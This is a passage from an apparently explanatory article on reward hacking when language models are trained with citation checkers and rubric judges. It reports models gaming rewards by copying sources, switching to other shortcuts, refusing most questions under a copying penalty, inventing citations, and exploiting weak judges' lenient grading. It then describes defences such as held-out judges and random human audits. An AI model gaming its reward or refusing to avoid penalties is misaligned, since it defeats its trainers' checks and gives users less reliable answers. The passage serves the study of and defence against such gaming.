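| GRPO, staying close to the original model | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
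| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

Every version earned a higher reward but found fewer of the expected answers. Penalising one shortcut mostly led the model to another. With the copying penalty, the model refused almost two-thirds of the questions.

Their remedy gives each sentence its own reward. The reward is zero if the sentence is mostly copied, empty or unsupported. Otherwise it is $1 + \log_2 p$, where $p$ is the checker's probability that the sentence is supported, which must be above 0.5. The reward is 0.58 when $p$ is 0.75, and 1 when $p$ is 1. Training then compares each sentence with all the others sampled for the same question, so a copied sentence does not benefit from being in a good answer.

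Across four models and five datasets, this cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. The increase in number is better evidence of improved grounding than a higher support rate alone, because the number of supported sentences falls if a model just writes less. However, a close paraphrase doesn't count as copying, and the trained models refused less often even when the sources didn't contain an answer. The largest model had only nine billion parameters.

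### Weak judges and incomplete rubrics

A model can exploit a rubric too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions. Either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) decided which criteria each answer met. The researchers then counted how many of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met were unanimously rejected by a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

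With the weak judge, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. A citation checker makes the same mistake when it passes a sentence because the source supports half of it.

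After training with the stronger judge, the model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise. Judges using the rubric preferred them to the original model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original's. Even a perfect judge can't prevent the declines in correctness, relevance and conciseness if the rubric mostly lists things to include, as DRACO's accuracy criteria do.

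Judges can also be too strict. The citation checkers that Leung and colleagues tested rejected many good citations, and they warn that a model trained on such verdicts may hedge too much or cite too little.

### Separate judges, sources and human audits

The most practical defence is a second judge that never influences the training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the writer's answers every 20 steps, on questions unlike those used in training. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the stronger judge's level off or fall, the writer is probably exploiting the training judge. A review loop without training can get a similar check from a judge in a new session that sees only the current draft. In Pan and colleagues' test, a judge like this stayed close to human opinion.

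A second judge can make the same kinds of mistakes as the first, though. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak and strong judges made nearly the same mix of mistakes, but in very different quantities. So it also helps to track simple measures, such as the number of supported claims, the length of the text, and how much of it is copied. The collapse from 74 words to 14 would have been obvious from the word count alone.

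The judge also needs access to the sources. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that an invented citation looks as well supported as a real one to an evaluator that doesn't check it. A reward based on appearance can therefore teach a model to invent citations. But the copying experiment, in which the checker read every passage, showed that access to the sources isn't enough.

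People still have to audit some of the claims. In Leung and colleagues' study, six models labeled each citation and a person settled the cases on which they disagreed. In these cases, each model matched the person's ruling on whether the source supported the claim only 43% to 67% of the time. Disagreements are therefore worth auditing, but an audit limited to them would miss any trick that gets bad claims accepted by all the judges. Auditing a random sample of accepted claims can catch such a trick. If 5% of accepted claims are bad in the same way, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one.

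Human checks can also confirm that a gain is real. When annotators read answers from one of Pham and colleagues' models, they found 24.8% of its sentences unsupported, down from 33.2% before training. That drop is smaller than the median drop in the automatic evaluation, but it doesn't rely on a model to judge the answers.
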